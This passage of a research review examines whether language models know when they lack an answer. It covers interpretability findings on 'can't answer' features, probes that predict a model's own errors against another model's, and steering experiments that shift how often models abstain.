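Fine-tuning might work by connecting "I don't know" to something the model already computes. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for such a mechanism with sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into separate patterns. Some of these patterns indicate whether the model recognizes a named athlete or film. The autoencoders learned the patterns from the base model, before its chat fine-tuning, yet altering them in the chat model changed whether it refused to answer. The researchers suggest that chat fine-tuning reused an existing mechanism.

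Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced a mechanism of this kind in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024. When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model apologized that it had no record of such a person. They found a group of "can't answer" features (patterns of activity that match a recognizable concept) that become active by default whenever a user asks a question. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen the "can't answer" features.

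When the question was about Michael Jordan, features for known people and known answers became active and suppressed the "can't answer" group, and the model replied "Basketball". Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a plain-language account of the same work, describes declining as the model's default, which recognition switches off.

Lindsey and colleagues tested this by changing the features directly. When they strengthened the "known answer" features for Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport, such as chess. When they weakened those features for Jordan, it sometimes gave uncertain replies such as "Hypothetical". Strengthening the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan. The changes also had to be very large compared with normal activity, so the researchers concluded that they had found only part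 of the mechanism. Their method gives a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and the published cases are among these successes.

The circuit also explains one kind of hallucination. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous paper that he did not write, but it declined when asked about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher. Karpathy's name had weakly activated the "known answer" features, although the model evidently couldn't recall a paper by him. Weakening those features enough made the model decline.

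This is the best evidence that training draws on a signal the model already has, but the signal tracks whether a name is familiar, which is a rough guide to whether the model knows a particular fact about the person. Familiarity also partly reflects how hard a question is for models in general, because people who are famous in one model's training data are usually famous in another's. Ashuach and colleagues found that a probe keeps much of its ability to predict errors on factual questions when the question is reduced to its names and nouns.

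### Can another model predict the errors as well?

A model with private knowledge of its own limits should predict its errors better than an outside observer. Ashuach and colleagues tested this on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, using three sets of factual questions and two of maths problems. They trained a probe to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly from its hidden state at the end of the question. They then trained other probes to predict the same model's errors from the hidden states of a different model given the same question.

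Across all the questions, the models had no consistent advantage in predicting their own errors. Gemma's hidden states did have an advantage on factual questions, but they also predicted the other models' errors best, so they probably just carry better information about the questions. This favors the difficulty explanation, at least for most of what a probe detects.

On factual questions that one model got right and the other got wrong, the probe on the model's own hidden states did better in all nine combinations of model and dataset. The advantage was close to zero in the early layers and grew in the deeper ones, which fits the idea that it comes from the model's attempt to retrieve a fact. For maths, there was no advantage even on the questions where the models differed. This makes sense because the difficulty of a maths problem depends mostly on the problem, while which obscure facts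 a model has retained depends on its training.

The advantage was small. In an extended version that added a 32-billion-parameter model, it averaged about 0.02 in AUROC for the three original models. The reported figures also imply that the models' own probes had an AUROC of only about 0.5 to 0.6 on these questions, not much better than guessing. The models have some private information about factual recall, but a probe can extract little of it on the questions where it would matter most.

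Research on whether models can predict their own behavior more generally is divided. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) asked models to predict their own behavior from a record of their past behavior. Their predictions correlated at 0.19 with what they did, while those of an outside model reading the same record correlated at 0.28. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B to predict their own behavior and each other's, and each model predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself.

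*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) provides evidence for the opposite view. Readers predicted a model's behavior better from its own explanation of an answer than from one by a different model that had given the same answer, even when the other model was stronger. This may not conflict with the earlier results, because an explanation can reveal the rule a model is applying, and that rule could be easier to report than whether a remembered fact is right. Only the probe experiments concern errors directly.

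### Changing a model's confidence from the inside

The probe experiments show what information is present in a model, but not what happens if someone changes it. Kumaran and colleagues tested this in Gemma 3 27B on multiple-choice questions with an option to abstain. They took 50 questions that the model answered correctly, 25 on which it was confident and 25 on which it was not, and calculated the average difference in internal activity between the two sets. They then added this difference to the model's activity on new questions, or subtracted it.

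Without the vector, Gemma abstained on 28% of the questions. It abstained on 66.5% at the strongest low-confidence setting and on 7% at the strongest high-confidence setting. Most of the effect came from moving probability between the abstention option and the real answers. This is a little less surprising because the vector was built by defining "confident" as the best answer being far more probable than abstaining, so it already contained the model's tendency to abstain.

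This internal confidence controlled how much Gemma abstained, but it was a poor guide to which answers were wrong. At the most cautious setting, 59% of Gemma's answers were right, and at the boldest, 54%. By those figures, the 60 or so extra answers per 100 questions at the boldest setting were right about half the time, so withholding them removed nearly as many right answers as wrong ones. Changing the confidence mostly changed how many questions Gemma answered, with little effect on how often its answers were right. Under the caution explanation, training should have much the same effect.

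Kumaran and colleagues could not alter GPT-4o internally, but they found that confidence predicted its abstention about ten times as strongly as question difficulty did. This does not rule out the difficulty explanation, because they measured difficulty by how often GPT-4o got the question right. The comparison therefore cannot separate GPT-4o's own knowledge from what is hard for every model.

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied the moment of decision in ten open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters. Just before the reply begins, they compared the most probable opening word of an answer with the most probable opening word of an abstention:

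Δ = (logit of the best answering token) − (logit of the best abstaining token).

A positive Δ means the model is about to answer, and the sign of Δ matched the full reply 97.6% of the time. Δ separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.81, yet it was positive on 27% of the unanswerable ones. In those cases the signal was present but too weak to stop the model from answering.

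They traced Δ to typically about 5% of the model's components. Components that push toward answering tend to act in earlier layers, and those that push toward abstaining act later and often don't reverse the decision. Here too, strengthening the abstaining components only made the model more cautious. The share of unanswerable questions it answered fell from 30% to 20%, but the share of answerable questions it declined rose from 32% to 42%.

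A small classifier that read each component's contribution separately raised the share of correct decisions from 69% to 81% and cut needless abstentions from 32% to 13%. The gain shrank to about 7 points on two datasets not used in training. The models' internal activity therefore contained more information about whether a question was answerable than their replies showed. Nguyen and colleagues did not study wrong answers to answerable questions, so the result does not show that a model also has unused knowledge of those mistakes.

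### What a failed prompt leaves open

A prompted model can fail to abstain even if it can detect that its answer is doubtful. It may not apply the instruction to the question, or it may be unable to compare its confidence with a stated threshold. Moon's small models barely responded to the threshold even when the prompt gave the probability that they were right.

Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, declined to say which sport Michael Batkin plays when asked in the normal chat format. When Lindsey and colleagues gave it the unfinished sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" without that format, it continued with "pickleball". The name was equally unfamiliar both times, but the second prompt lacked the chat format in which the model had learned to decline.

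Kumaran and colleagues also had to reword their threshold prompt before Gemma 3 27B would abstain often enough. At a threshold of 100%, 13 of their 20 paraphrases made the model abstain on more than 80% of the questions. Someone who tried only the original prompt might have concluded that Gemma could not act on its uncertainty. Similarly, Yang and Wang's narrower question showed that Opus 5 could recognize impossible engineering problems that it had been accepting.

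A successful prompt does not prove self-knowledge either. The models Ling and colleagues tested chose the option "Cerulean" nearly as often as "Unknown", and many of their abstentions were on puzzles they could solve.

### What a successful probe leaves open

A probe is trained on thousands of graded answers, which the model doesn't have when it replies, and it can find signs of error that play no part in the model's decision to answer. The probe may also be detecting something simpler than self-knowledge, since Kapoor and colleagues' probe did about as well as classifiers that could learn only which questions a model tends to miss.

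In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) had each model answer a question and rate its confidence, without telling it that it would later choose whether to abstain. The model then saw its answer again and decided whether to give it to a user or reply "I don't know". In the four models that did not reason first, stated confidence predicted this decision much better than it predicted whether the answer was right, typically by 0.13 in AUROC. The gap was close to zero for calibrated token probabilities.

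In Gemma 3 and Gemma 4, the internal state just after the answer indicated whether the model would later abstain, even before the prompt mentioned abstaining. The direction in that state associated with abstaining was almost unrelated to the one associated with being right. Adding a direction linked to stated confidence changed how often Gemma 4 abstained. A researcher could therefore train a probe that accurately detects these models' errors, and the models' decisions to abstain would still depend mostly on something other than correctness. However, every model abstained more often after wrong answers than after right ones, by 3 to 22 percentage points.

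Even the confidence that a model states may have little effect on whether it answers. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, small models were told the scoring rule, but on average they were only 6 percentage points more likely to answer when their stated confidence was above the threshold than when it was below. A model that acted on its own estimate would have answered every question above the threshold and none below it.

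Behavior across models suggests a similar separation. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026) tested 14 models on invented people and things, recent events, obscure facts and documents with details missing. The models that abstained most did not reliably have the stated confidence that best matched their accuracy. The evidence is weak because it covers only 14 models, and Şenol and colleagues make no claim about what the models know internally.

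A cleaner version of Cheng and colleagues' experiment could tell the three explanations apart. It would train two copies of a model, one on its own labels and one on another model's, with the same share of "I don't know" replies. It would then compare both copies with the original model given a cautious prompt, using questions where the two models disagree and having every system answer the same share of them. If training brings out self-knowledge, the copy trained on its own labels should do best. If training teaches the model which questions are hard, the two copies should tie, and if it only adds caution, neither should beat the prompted model. The small advantage Ashuach and colleagues found suggests that a model's own labels would help slightly on factual questions and not at all in maths.
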